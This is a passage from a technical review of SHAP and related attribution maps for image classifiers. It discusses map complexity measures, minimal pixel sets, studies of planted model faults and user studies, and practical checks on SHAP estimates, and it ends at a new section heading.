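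Low totals can still explain the grey, but only through differences within the weaker network's plot. Ten digits with ten maps each have 78,400 SHAP values, and the largest 78 or so set the colour range, so a single digit with strong values could make the other nine look pale. This would happen if the network were sure of some digits and unsure of others, as a network with 87% accuracy probably is. A few large values that cancel out could have the same effect.

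An older version of SHAP's documentation lists no option for fixing the colour range, but putting both networks' maps in one plot would give them the same range. If the weaker network's maps were still paler, that would support the explanation that low totals make them pale. Paleness would then be a limited test of accuracy, because the totals only measure how far the probabilities are from their base values, and a confidently wrong network would have large totals.

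### Measuring the complexity of a map

Complexity is a different property from paleness. It concerns how widely a map spreads its importance, whatever the total. One common measure is entropy. First convert the absolute SHAP values into shares that add up to 1, then combine the shares:

$$p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If ten pixels of an MNIST digit have equal SHAP values and the rest have values of zero, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. If all 784 pixels have equal values, the entropy is 6.66, the maximum.

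The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, runs in the opposite direction:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \bigl|\,|\phi_i| - |\phi_j|\,\bigr|}{2n \sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels. The index is 0 when all the pixels have equal values and 0.987 when ten of the 784 have equal nonzero values and the rest are zero. Multiplying every SHAP value by 0.2 changes neither measure, so a weak network's map does not become more complex just because its total is small. It becomes more complex if the network responds slightly to many areas, or if errors in the SHAP values do not shrink in proportion to the values.

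The entropy of a SHAP map can depend heavily on how negative values are handled. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) shifts its attribution maps so that no value is negative before it calculates entropy. Suppose a SHAP map has one pixel at −0.5 and 783 at zero. If we take absolute values, the entropy is 0. Adding 0.5 to every value instead gives the negative pixel no importance and all the others equal importance, so the entropy is almost at its maximum.

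A map's complexity also depends on more than the model's accuracy. The same paper used a masking method instead of SHAP and found that maps from shallower networks tended to have slightly higher entropy than those from deeper networks of equal accuracy. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) compares maps from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, with maps from versions trained to withstand small image changes designed to mislead them. Entropy and the Gini index both differed consistently between the two groups of maps, particularly in how they changed when the researchers summarised the maps over larger blocks of pixels.

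Neither measure depends on where the pixels are. A hundred red pixels have the same entropy whether they form a solid square or are scattered across the map. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) therefore uses local entropy, the average entropy within small patches of the map, and treats high values as a sign of scatter. It also measures how much of a map's importance lies on the boundary of the highlighted area. The boundary holds 36% of the importance in an evenly red square of 10 × 10 pixels, and all of it when the hundred pixels are isolated.

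A low complexity score does not show that a map is good. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses a complexity measure based on the active fraction of the map, and notes that a completely blank map gets the best possible score. A SHAP map can be blank because effects cancel, as in the exclusive-or example. The paper also constructs naive maps that score well on both complexity and how well the highlighted area preserves the model's confidence.

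### The area needed to keep a label

Another way to measure complexity is to find the smallest part of an image that is enough for the network to choose the same label. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared these areas for correct and incorrect labels. They used a program called ReX, which works in four steps:

1. Divide the image into four parts and test every combination of visible and masked parts.
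2. Keep the combinations that preserve the label, and divide their parts into smaller ones for further tests.
3. Repeat the process from different random divisions, 20 times by default, and rank the pixels by their estimated responsibility for the label.
4. Start from a fully masked image and add pixels in ranked order until the original label returns.

The result is approximately the smallest sufficient set, since finding the exact one would take too long. Unlike a SHAP map, it contains no signs or amounts, only enough pixels to reproduce the label.

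Kelly and colleagues tested 15 networks of five types on 500 labelled ImageNet photographs. In every network, the sets were larger on average for incorrect labels:

| Network | Accuracy | Correct labels | Incorrect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 Large | 88.0% | 7.5% of image | 12.2% of image |
| EVA Giant | 89.4% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| ViT Large | 90.0% | 9.8% | 11.1% |
| ResNet 152-B A2 | 84.2% | 13.6% | 18.7% |
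| Inception V3 | 80.0% | 23.1% | 27.1% |

After allowing for differences between the networks, they estimated that an incorrect label added 2.6 percentage points to the area, with a standard error of 0.4. A check on a second collection, Caltech-256, gave 3.3 points, but it used only 50 photographs, on which the 15 networks together made fewer than 40 errors.

This supports the idea that evidence for wrong labels is more spread out, but the effect is much smaller than the differences between networks. The average area ranged from 5% of the image for one ConvNext network to 25% for one Inception network. Inception V3 therefore needed far more of the image when it was right than ConvNext-V2 Large did when it was wrong. Accuracy does not explain all of this range, since ViT Huge V1 and ConvNext-V2 Large had almost the same accuracy but average areas of 15.6% and 8.1%.

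How the networks respond to masking probably explains some of the variation in set size. A set can be very small only if the network still recognises an image that is nearly all filler. Kelly and colleagues suggest that large sets may come from networks that perform poorly on such images, and that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting.

### Whether complexity can diagnose a single image

Kelly and colleagues say that an incorrect label has a small effect, but suggest that users could check whether the area for a new image is more typical of the network's past correct labels or its incorrect ones. The usefulness of this check depends on how much the area varies from image to image.

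Suppose the areas for ConvNext-V2 Large follow one bell curve for correct labels and another for incorrect labels, each with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The network mislabels 12% of photographs. If it needs 12.2% of a new photograph, the average for an error, the probability that the label is wrong rises only from 12% to about 16%. Even if it needs 20%, the probability is about 34%, so the label is still probably right. The standard deviation is an assumption, but it would have to be much smaller for the check to work well on one image.

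In one of the study's examples, an EVA network and a ConvNext network needed areas of similar size in similar places to classify a photograph with the official label "home theater". EVA gave the official label, but ConvNext gave "television". In another example, the best networks of all five types classified a grey fox as a hyena. The pixels they needed were around the centre and rear of the body and never included the tail, whose black stripe and tip help people recognise the species. In that case, the location of the pixels was more informative than their number.

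Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their software finds a set of pixels that guarantees the label as long as every other pixel stays within a fixed distance of its original value. No pixel in the set can be dropped without losing the guarantee. They found the size of the set useful for detecting incorrect predictions and unfamiliar images, such as photographs and road signs shown to a network trained on MNIST digits.

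The guarantee may explain why size works better here. If two classes are nearly tied, small changes to many different pixels could reverse their order, so the set has to include more pixels. But the network's probabilities already show this, so a measure of complexity is worth calculating only if it adds information.

The chest X-ray study tested whether a map's concentration on the chest could separate correct reports from false ones. Each of its two networks made 303,768 decisions, and between 47% and 66% of the findings they reported at each hospital were false. The study scored each measure by how often it ranked a randomly picked correct report above a randomly picked false one, so a useless measure would score 0.5. At the training hospital, the concentration of the Grad-CAM maps scored 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer, while the networks' confidence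 scored 0.646 and 0.660. Adding concentration to a check based on confidence never raised the score by more than 0.011.

The study used expected gradients to calculate SHAP maps for up to 500 X-rays per hospital. For the convolutional network, the concentration of these maps scored 0.454 at the training hospital and 0.556 in Hanoi, so more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at one hospital and slightly fewer at the other. For the transformer, the SHAP and LIME scores stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 at every hospital.

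These results are stronger evidence against diagnosing single images from SHAP maps than Kelly and colleagues' results, because they include SHAP and come from far more decisions. But they concern only how much of the positive importance falls on the chest. Most of it could fall there and still be scattered in specks, and the study did not test entropy or the other measures of scatter.

### Thirty thousand small networks

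Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, examined how a network's maps change as the network improves, which comparing right and wrong labels within one network does not show. They used 30,000 small networks for each of four image collections. All the networks had the same three-layer design but differed in settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and optimisation method. Their accuracy on MNIST ranged from 4% to 98%.

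Karimi and colleagues measured how much changing a setting altered a network's prediction for an image and how much it altered the attribution map. If maps reflect predictions, settings that change one a lot should also change the other a lot. They sorted the networks into eight accuracy bands and calculated the correlation between the two changes within each band.

The correlation rose with accuracy for two of the four methods they tested, plain gradients and integrated gradients. This suggests that the maps of weak networks track their predictions less closely. But the strongest correlations were only about 0.5, and they fell again in the most accurate 1% of networks. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, did not show this rise.

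Karimi and colleagues also separated the influence that reached a map through the prediction from the influence that bypassed it. They shuffled the predictions among the networks and recomputed each network's map for its newly assigned prediction. Any correlation that remained could not depend on the network's own prediction. They then compared the maps with an artificial ideal, an "explanation" that only repeats the prediction. The more accurate the networks were, the further the maps fell short of this ideal.

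Together, the two analyses do not show that maps consistently improve or worsen as accuracy rises. The ideal is also too strict a test of faithfulness. Two networks can make the same prediction from different pixels, so a training setting that changes which pixels a network uses should change its map even if the prediction stays the same.

The results are also hard to apply to SHAP. Karimi and colleagues left Shapley values to future work. The most similar method they tested is integrated gradients, but they set all negative values to zero, which would remove the blue half of a SHAP map. The range of accuracy was limited too. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, even the best networks classified only 50% to 57% of images correctly.

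### A study of small medical datasets

Sharma, Kafle and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinating Health*, did test SHAP. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays, using training sets of 50 to 1,000 images, and masked the pixels that each map ranked highest. They conclude that the faithfulness of the maps degrades critically when training data are scarce. Their scores do not show this for SHAP:

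| Training images | SHAP faithfulness | Grad-CAM faithfulness | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.0029 | 0.0064 | 0.9922 |
| 100 | −0.0021 | 0.0269 | 0.9976 |
| 200 | −0.0009 | 0.0028 | 0.9991 |
| 500 | −0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.9997 |
| 1,000 | −0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.9999 |

A negative score means masking the highest-ranked pixels did not lower the network's confidence. All the SHAP scores are negative and tiny, approaching zero as the training set grows. Grad-CAM's score was highest with 100 training images and close to zero with 500 and 1,000. If these scores measured faithfulness well, Grad-CAM's maps would be less faithful with more data, the opposite of the conclusion.

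The more likely explanation is the networks' extreme confidence. Suppose masking lowers the log-odds of a label by 2 in each of two networks. The probability falls from 0.9922 to about 0.945 in the first network, but only from 0.9999 to about 0.9993 in the second. The first fall is about 70 times larger. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that confidence near the ceiling can push the scores towards zero whatever the quality of the maps. Measuring the change in log-odds would have avoided much of the problem.

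The study also gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear which networks were weak. High confidence does not show that a network was accurate, since one trained on 50 images could be confidently wrong. The reported confidences are also inconsistent. The average for 50 training images is 0.9922, but the Grad-CAM masking curve for that network stays mostly between 0.65 and 0.72. The paper describes the SHAP baseline as zero in one place and as random noise in another. It gives no error margins, and it attributes Grad-CAM's high score at 100 images to chance variation in training.

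In the paper's example, the Grad-CAM map covered much of the image's edge when the network had 50 training images and was concentrated around the centre of the lungs when it had 1,000. The SHAP maps covered the image almost evenly in both cases and differed only in the size of their values. If that held for other images, a diffuse SHAP map would be poor evidence that a network had too little training data.

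## Whether a map can show that the model is at fault

Researchers need models with known faults to test whether maps reveal bad models. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and compared the resulting maps with what a good explanation should show. For most of the faults, they tested 15 attribution methods, including KernelSHAP and expected gradients but not Partition SHAP or DeepSHAP.

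### Misleading backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then had 97% accuracy on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. A faithful map of its predictions should mark the background.

They compared each map with an ideal one that gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal. They used the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures in small windows by brightness, contrast and pattern, then averages the results. Identical pictures score 1. KernelSHAP's maps scored 0.58 and expected gradients' maps scored 0.63, while random noise scored almost exactly 0.

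They also used a more lenient ideal, which weights the background by the same method's map of the background alone. KernelSHAP scored 0.78 on this, the lowest of the 15 methods, and VarGrad scored the highest at 0.98. This ideal partly tests whether a method's own maps are consistent with each other. Against the plain background, VarGrad scored only 0.075.

The maps responded to this fault, but the scores compare them with random noise, not with maps from a network trained on varied backgrounds. The scores therefore do not measure how easily a user could tell a biased network from a sound one.

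### Wrong training labels

For the next fault, Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training images, so that some dogs were labelled as birds and vice versa. They then compared two maps of each mislabelled image, one from a network trained with the wrong label and one from a network trained with the right one. The similarity between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method. They concluded that the maps might not help find mislabelled images.

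The maps may have been correct even though they looked alike. A dog's head could raise the score for "dog" in one network and the score for "bird" in the other, and both maps would mark the head. SHAP maps for the same class would at least differ in colour, which shows the sign, but several of the other methods discard the sign. The faulty network's accuracy on its own training images was only about 93%, so it had not learned all the wrong labels. For some of the mislabelled dogs it probably still predicted "dog", as the other network did.

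In a small additional test, Adebayo and colleagues tried influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a prediction. On 50 examples, they had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find the wrong labels. They considered this promising but said it needed much more testing.

### Reset weights

A programming error can replace some of a network's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues imitated this in VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, by randomizing its layers one at a time, starting from the output. Guided backpropagation and several related methods gave nearly the same maps even after the higher layers were randomized. These methods change the rules for passing importance backwards through the network and keep mainly the positive contributions.

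KernelSHAP is not in this group because it uses only the network's outputs. Its map therefore changes whenever resetting the weights changes how the outputs respond to masking. DeepSHAP does pass importance backwards by special rules, but this experiment does not show how it would behave.

### Unfamiliar images

The last planted fault comes closest to a model that is weak on one kind of image. Adebayo and colleagues ran pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing, through a network trained on that collection and three networks trained on other data. For each picture, they compared the map from each of the three networks with the map from the network trained on Fashion-MNIST.

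Besides visual similarity, they measured rank correlation, which sorts the pixels of each map by value and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. These are the averages over 190 pictures:

| Other network's training data | KernelSHAP: similarity | KernelSHAP: rank correlation | Expected gradients: similarity | Expected gradients: rank correlation |
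|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.41 | 0.034 | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.72 | 0.067 | 0.72 | 0.0003 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.38 | −0.045 | 0.64 | −0.0025 |

A network never trained on clothing could therefore have a map that looked much like the proper one, even though the two maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders. Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging such maps by eye. Their warning applies more consistently to expected gradients than to KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's similarity for the digit network was 0.41, the lowest of all the methods, so a careful viewer might have noticed a difference there. For the bird-and-dog network it was 0.72, as high as for expected gradients.

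### Why maps can look alike while their numbers disagree

Suppose a picture has four pixels of shirt on an empty background, and two networks' maps give the background pixels a value of zero. Their values for the shirt are:

| Shirt pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper network | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Other network | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

Both maps have the same four pixels coloured equally strongly and the rest blank, so at a glance both show a shirt. But only two of the four pixels have the same sign in both maps, and the maps' rank correlation is zero. In a real map with hundreds of small red and blue pixels, few people would notice which ones had changed colour.

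Shared blank space also raises the similarity index. If 60% of the windows are blank in both maps and the windows over the clothing have nothing in common, the average is still 0.60.

Maps from different networks can look alike partly because of the picture or the software. Expected gradients gives zero to any pixel that is black in both the picture and the background images, whatever the network. KernelSHAP with superpixels uses the same patches for every network, so their edges appear in every map.

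The low rank correlations could also come from random error in fitting KernelSHAP. Adebayo and colleagues fitted it to 1,000 masked copies of each picture, and random error in the fit can change the order of pixels with similar values.

Two similar maps can also both be faithful. A picture of a boot on an empty background contains little except the boot. One network may use the boot's outline to recognise it, while a digit network may respond to the same outline as if it were a pen stroke. Both maps would correctly mark the boot, so their similarity is not evidence against SHAP. But a user can't tell from the coloured areas alone which network was trained on this kind of image.

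### Whether people noticed the faults

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of whom reported some experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sold a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw four dogs at a time, each with the predicted breed and a map. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason. The maps came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, not from SHAP.

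The participants firmly rejected a model trained on random labels and a model whose last layer had random weights. They also gave poor ratings to a sound model that had to label breeds it had never been trained on. Their main reason in each case was that the predicted breeds were wrong.

They were much less certain about a model that had learned a particular background for each breed. The test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so the predicted breeds would have given little sign of the fault, and the maps had to reveal it. The average ratings were:

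| Map shown | Normal model | Model that used backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the ratings fell by more than 1.5 points, so these maps probably helped people notice the fault. With integrated gradients, the closest of the three to SHAP, the faulty model scored slightly higher than the normal one. For every type of map, most participants said the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

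Adebayo and colleagues note that people may have relied on the labels because dog breeds are fairly easy to check. Someone who can't read an X-ray might pay more attention to the map, but would also be less likely to know where the colour should be.

### Whether better-placed maps mean better models

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) came to doubt that a map marking the wrong area is a sign that the model will fail on new data. They believed it was when they started their research, as many users do.

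The experiments began with artificial pictures, each containing one or two crosses and a small box in a bottom corner. In the training pictures, the box was always in one corner when there was one cross and in the other when there were two. The test pictures had the corners swapped. An ordinary network learned to use the box, because finding the box is easier than counting crosses.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image of one class a higher score than a randomly chosen image of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ordinary network's AUC on the test pictures was 0, the lowest possible, so it ranked every pair the wrong way round. Its average map, made with integrated gradients, was clean and lay on the misleading box. A user could have found the fault from this map if they knew that only the crosses mattered, but would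 have approved the model if they judged the map by its tidiness.

Viviano and colleagues then trained other networks in ways meant to discourage them from using the box. In general, the more a network's map moved onto the crosses, the better its AUC. The exception was a network they trained on pictures in which they shuffled every pixel outside the area around the crosses, so it could not learn to use the box. It did well on the test pictures, although its map still marked the box as important.

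On real X-rays, the link between maps and performance largely disappeared. In one task, networks had to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays taken from either the front or the back of the patient. In the training set, 90% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from one view, while in the test set most came from the other. Viviano and colleagues compared each map with boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of pneumonia. They selected as many of the map's strongest pixels as the boxes contained, then divided the area common to both by the area covered by either, so a perfect match scores 1.

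They tested six ways of training a network and three attribution methods. Occlusion, the last of the three, covers one square of the image at a time and records how far the output changes:

| Training | AUC | Overlap: input gradient | Overlap: integrated gradients | Overlap: occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Pixels outside the boxes shuffled | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
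| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

ActDiff penalises a network if its internal features change when the pixels outside the boxes are shuffled. It raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, the best result, but the overlap fell slightly for all three attribution methods. GradMask, which penalises gradients outside the boxes, produced the best-placed input-gradient maps but an AUC no better than guessing.

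The overlaps in this task are all low, and some may be no better than chance. If the boxes cover a tenth of the image, pixels chosen at random would have an overlap of about 0.05. Differences between overlaps of 0.02 and 0.08 are therefore a weak basis for ranking the networks' maps. Because all the overlaps are low, a doctor who rejected every network with a badly placed map would have rejected the best network along with the worst.

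The other task was to detect an enlarged heart. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients came from one hospital collection, while most of those in the test set came from another. The link between overlap and AUC was a little stronger here. ActDiff raised the overlap between the integrated gradients map and the expected region from 0.33 to 0.58, and the AUC from 0.70 to 0.73. But shuffling the pixels outside that region gave a higher AUC, 0.77, with an overlap of only 0.38. Ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 when the hospital was unrelated to the disease, so moving the map towards the expected region recovered little of the lost performance.

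A map may not reveal the cause of an error, because a misleading cue can lie in the same area as the signs of disease. The view from which an X-ray was taken affects how the lungs look, as well as the shoulders and torso, so a network can use a misleading cue inside the area that a doctor would examine. A map centred on the lungs would look right but would not show whether the network was using signs of disease or signs of the view. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that none of their training methods removes misleading cues inside the marked region.

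They also caution that they used small medical datasets and made the differences between training and test data unusually large. The results for networks trained to move their maps may not apply to ordinary networks, and they did not test SHAP. Dembinsky and colleagues did include SHAP in their experiments with pictures of clothing and found a similar result. Training on the maps themselves increased the importance placed on the clothing much more than it increased accuracy.

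### Guessing the wrong label

If maps explain errors, people who see them should be better at guessing what error the model made. Shen and Huang tested this twice, and both times workers guessed less accurately with maps than without. In the first experiment, accuracy was 73% with maps and 81% without. The second experiment used 200 new images and kept the two groups of workers separate, and accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without.

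Before the experiments, Shen and Huang had sorted misclassified images by the likely cause of the error. The results of the second experiment differed greatly between causes:

| Likely cause of the error | Images | Correct guesses with maps | Correct guesses without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true and predicted classes look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| The model relied on the background or setting | 18 | 41% | 59% |
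| The model used only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| The model labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| The official label may be wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

The workers chose from five labels, four of them picked at random from the other ImageNet classes. When the true and predicted classes looked alike, a worker could often succeed by choosing the label that best fit the picture, without knowing anything about the model. The maps may have distracted workers from this easy method, which would explain part of the harm even if the maps were faithful.

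The result for backgrounds is harder to excuse, because a map should be good at showing that a model used the shower rather than the shower curtain. The result comes from only 18 images, but the first experiment showed the same effect. The maps did slightly better when the cause was a particular part or object, although these gains were small enough to be due to chance.

Shen and Huang showed each worker five maps at once, made with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of an image that best preserves the output. They suggest that the maps may not describe the model well enough, that heatmaps may be a poor format for people, or that the methods may work badly on images the classifier gets wrong. Their experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, because every image was misclassified and they didn't measure how faithful the maps were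 to the model.

### Deciding whether to accept a label

Users often have to decide whether a label is right. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 members of the public, using ImageNet photographs and a harder set of 120 dog breeds. They tried SHAP in a pilot study but dropped it, along with plain and integrated gradients, because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

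Every participant saw the image, the predicted label and the model's confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation map, a map from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier, or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. These are the percentages of correct decisions on unaltered images, half of which the model had misclassified:

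| Shown in addition to the confidence | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, label wrong | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 60.8 | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1 | 59.4 | 77.9 | 39.5 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7 | 60.3 | 79.0 | 32.5 |
| Prominent-object map | 83.8 | 60.4 | 71.2 | 46.2 |
| Three training images | 89.3 | 63.3 | 79.6 | 33.0 |

The two attribution methods, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, mainly made people more willing to accept the model's label, which helped when the label was right but hurt when it was wrong. The harm was greatest on images of dogs that the model had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.8. People caught 25.9% of these errors when they saw only the model's confidence, 19.6% with Grad-CAM and 15.2% with Extremal Perturbation. The maps often marked a broad area of the dog's body, which looks reasonable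 for almost any breed.

People caught the most errors on dog images when they saw the prominent-object map, even though it contains no information about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to people rejecting more labels with these maps, including more correct ones.

The overall result also depends on the mix of right and wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that on the original ImageNet collection, where most labels are right, people's accuracy would rise from 84.8% with the confidence alone to as much as 88.8% with a map. Much of Grad-CAM's benefit came from people accepting correct labels that the model was already sure of, so the columns for wrong labels matter more to someone who wants to understand a model on a data type where it is usually wrong.

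### Complexity, faithfulness and usefulness

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether maps teach people how a model behaves. Participants studied a few images with the model's predictions, and most also saw maps. They then had to predict the model's labels for new images without any maps. Liking a map would not by itself help them on this test. The study had 1,150 participants and covered six attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and occlusion, but not SHAP.

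In one task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its labels with 84.1% accuracy after the last of three training sessions, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none. Several methods also helped on a task where the model sorted leaves into two plant families that most people can't tell apart.

In the remaining task, people predicted the model's labels for photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the model had misclassified. None of the six methods helped. After the last session, people without maps scored 58.8% and people with maps scored between 54.1% and 62.6%. These differences could easily be due to chance.

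Colin and colleagues measured the maps' faithfulness with a deletion score and found no sign that more faithful maps were more useful. If anything, they were slightly less useful. The researchers then measured each map's complexity by how far JPEG, a standard image format, could compress it. The simplest maps were the most useful on the husky task, but the result on the leaves was unclear. A cluttered map may well be harder to use, but the fox maps were no more complex than the others, so clutter did not explain why maps failed on misclassified images.

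The similarity between the two classes' highlighted areas explained more, and maps were least useful where those areas looked most alike. Snow and grass look different, so a map that marks the background gives people a rule they can apply. Both species have ears, and a map that marks a fox's ears doesn't show whether the model used their shape, their colour or the fur around them. This evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, but it fits the overlapping maps of bark in Ali and colleagues' study of trees.

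Unlike most of these maps, SHAP gives signs and amounts, so a difference map for the two kinds of fox could at least show which parts of the image favoured each. People would still have to work out what the model had detected in those parts. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that builds on this research, turns to methods that identify the visual concepts a network uses, because ordinary maps show only where in the image it detected something.

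### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* raised the question of whether someone could judge a network's accuracy from its maps alone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar question in *Conversational Explanations*. They showed 60 people the maps of three networks with accuracies of 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% and asked which network would be most accurate on new images. For each image shown, the three networks gave the same label, so participants could tell them apart only by their maps. Each participant saw maps from one method (LIME, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or SHAP).

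People chose best with Grad-CAM. With LIME, the method most like KernelSHAP, two of the groups began with an accuracy of 0.36, barely above the 0.33 expected from guessing. One of these groups scored 0.32 after reading about the maps for 15 minutes, and the other scored 0.44 after discussing them with a general-purpose chatbot. Across all the methods, people improved most after talking to a chatbot that the researchers had trained to explain the maps, so part of the difficulty was understanding what a map is.

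The study can't show that maps identify better networks in general. Zhang and colleagues picked images for which the more accurate network had the more reasonable map, because they wanted to test people's understanding and not the maps. They acknowledge that maps do not always contain the information needed to choose a model. Each combination of attribution method and group also had only five people. If people struggle with LIME maps even on images chosen to make the answer visible, they are unlikely to do better on an arbitrary misclassified sketch.

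Other recent studies don't measure whether people can find a model's faults. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision whether gradient maps gave enough information and made them trust a classification. Such trust is only desirable if it is warranted, and Nguyen and colleagues' results for dogs show how easily people can accept a wrong label when the map looks reasonable.

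*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) introduces a version of SHAP that assigns values to connected shapes in the image instead of pixels or rectangular patches. In a user study, people found its explanations easy to use and preferred them to those of standard methods. This is encouraging for readability, but people can prefer a map without being able to tell from it why a model went wrong.

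## Tests that separate a poor fit from a weak model

Users often can't tell from a SHAP map whether the network or the explanation is at fault, so they have to experiment on the network. Seven tests can help, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least work. The order also matters because random error in the SHAP values can make a map fail a later test that the exact values would pass.

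The user should first write down the output to explain, the division into patches, the filler for masked patches and the number of model runs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to researchers leaving a choice like these unstated. For a misclassified image, the most useful output is usually the wrong class's raw score minus the true class's, which gives the difference map. Each test should then change one thing at a time.

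### Repeat the calculation

One test is to rerun SHAP on the same network and image with a new random seed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) does this for models of tabular data rather than images, comparing the SHAP values from five seeds while keeping each model fixed. The values could differ substantially even when the model was confident, so an unstable map does not by itself indicate a weak model.

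The next step is to increase the number of runs. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that KernelSHAP's sampling noise follows the square-root rule. It also shows that if the effects of the parts add up, the estimates are exact once there are enough different masks to determine them. Random error that remains after thousands of masks is therefore a sign that the parts interact.

*SIM-Shapley* (2025) introduces a faster relative of KernelSHAP that stops when the largest standard error of any part is small compared with the gap between the highest and lowest SHAP values. The software described in *shapr* (2025) estimates the error by resampling the masks it has already used, and adds masks until the error falls below a threshold. The paper cites a suggested threshold of 0.01. If the SHAP values range from −0.05 to 0.15 and the largest standard error is 0.01, the ratio of error to range is 5%. Reducing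 it to 1% takes 25 times as many runs.

The exact order of the patches can take longer to settle. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) considers KernelSHAP's default number of samples ample for its tabular data. But when it sampled until the top two ranks were statistically stable, with a limit of 50,000 samples, it found too few suitable test cases in one dataset. Counting how many of the ten highest patches two runs share is more practical than comparing the patches' order.

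For Partition SHAP, the user should raise the limit on model runs instead of changing the seed, because the method draws no random masks. For DeepSHAP, the user should draw a new set of background images.

Specks that move between runs are noise, but a pattern that stays the same may still be an error in the explanation, caused by masking or by DeepSHAP's approximation.

### Check the sum

The SHAP values and the base value should add up to the network's score for the unmasked image. For DeepSHAP, a mismatch usually means that the software has mishandled a layer of the network, and the map should be discarded. For expected gradients, a small mismatch is normal but should shrink with more draws.

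KernelSHAP automatically passes a test of whether its values add up to the right total, because its regression forces them to. If noise makes one patch's value 0.10 too high, the other values are 0.10 too low in total, and the sum is still correct. Partition SHAP also passes automatically, because each cut divides a region's value between its two halves.

The check is still useful for these methods if the user gets the score separately by running the classifier as usual. A mismatch then shows that SHAP has explained something else, such as the wrong class, a probability instead of a raw score, or an image with different preprocessing.

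A harder test of the software is to run it on a linear model, where a simple formula gives the exact SHAP values. Balfaqih and Arief (2026) did this with their own KernelSHAP program in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* and found errors below 0.000005. This rules out most programming mistakes, but a linear model has no interactions, so the test can't show how well SHAP describes a deep network.

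### Change the masking

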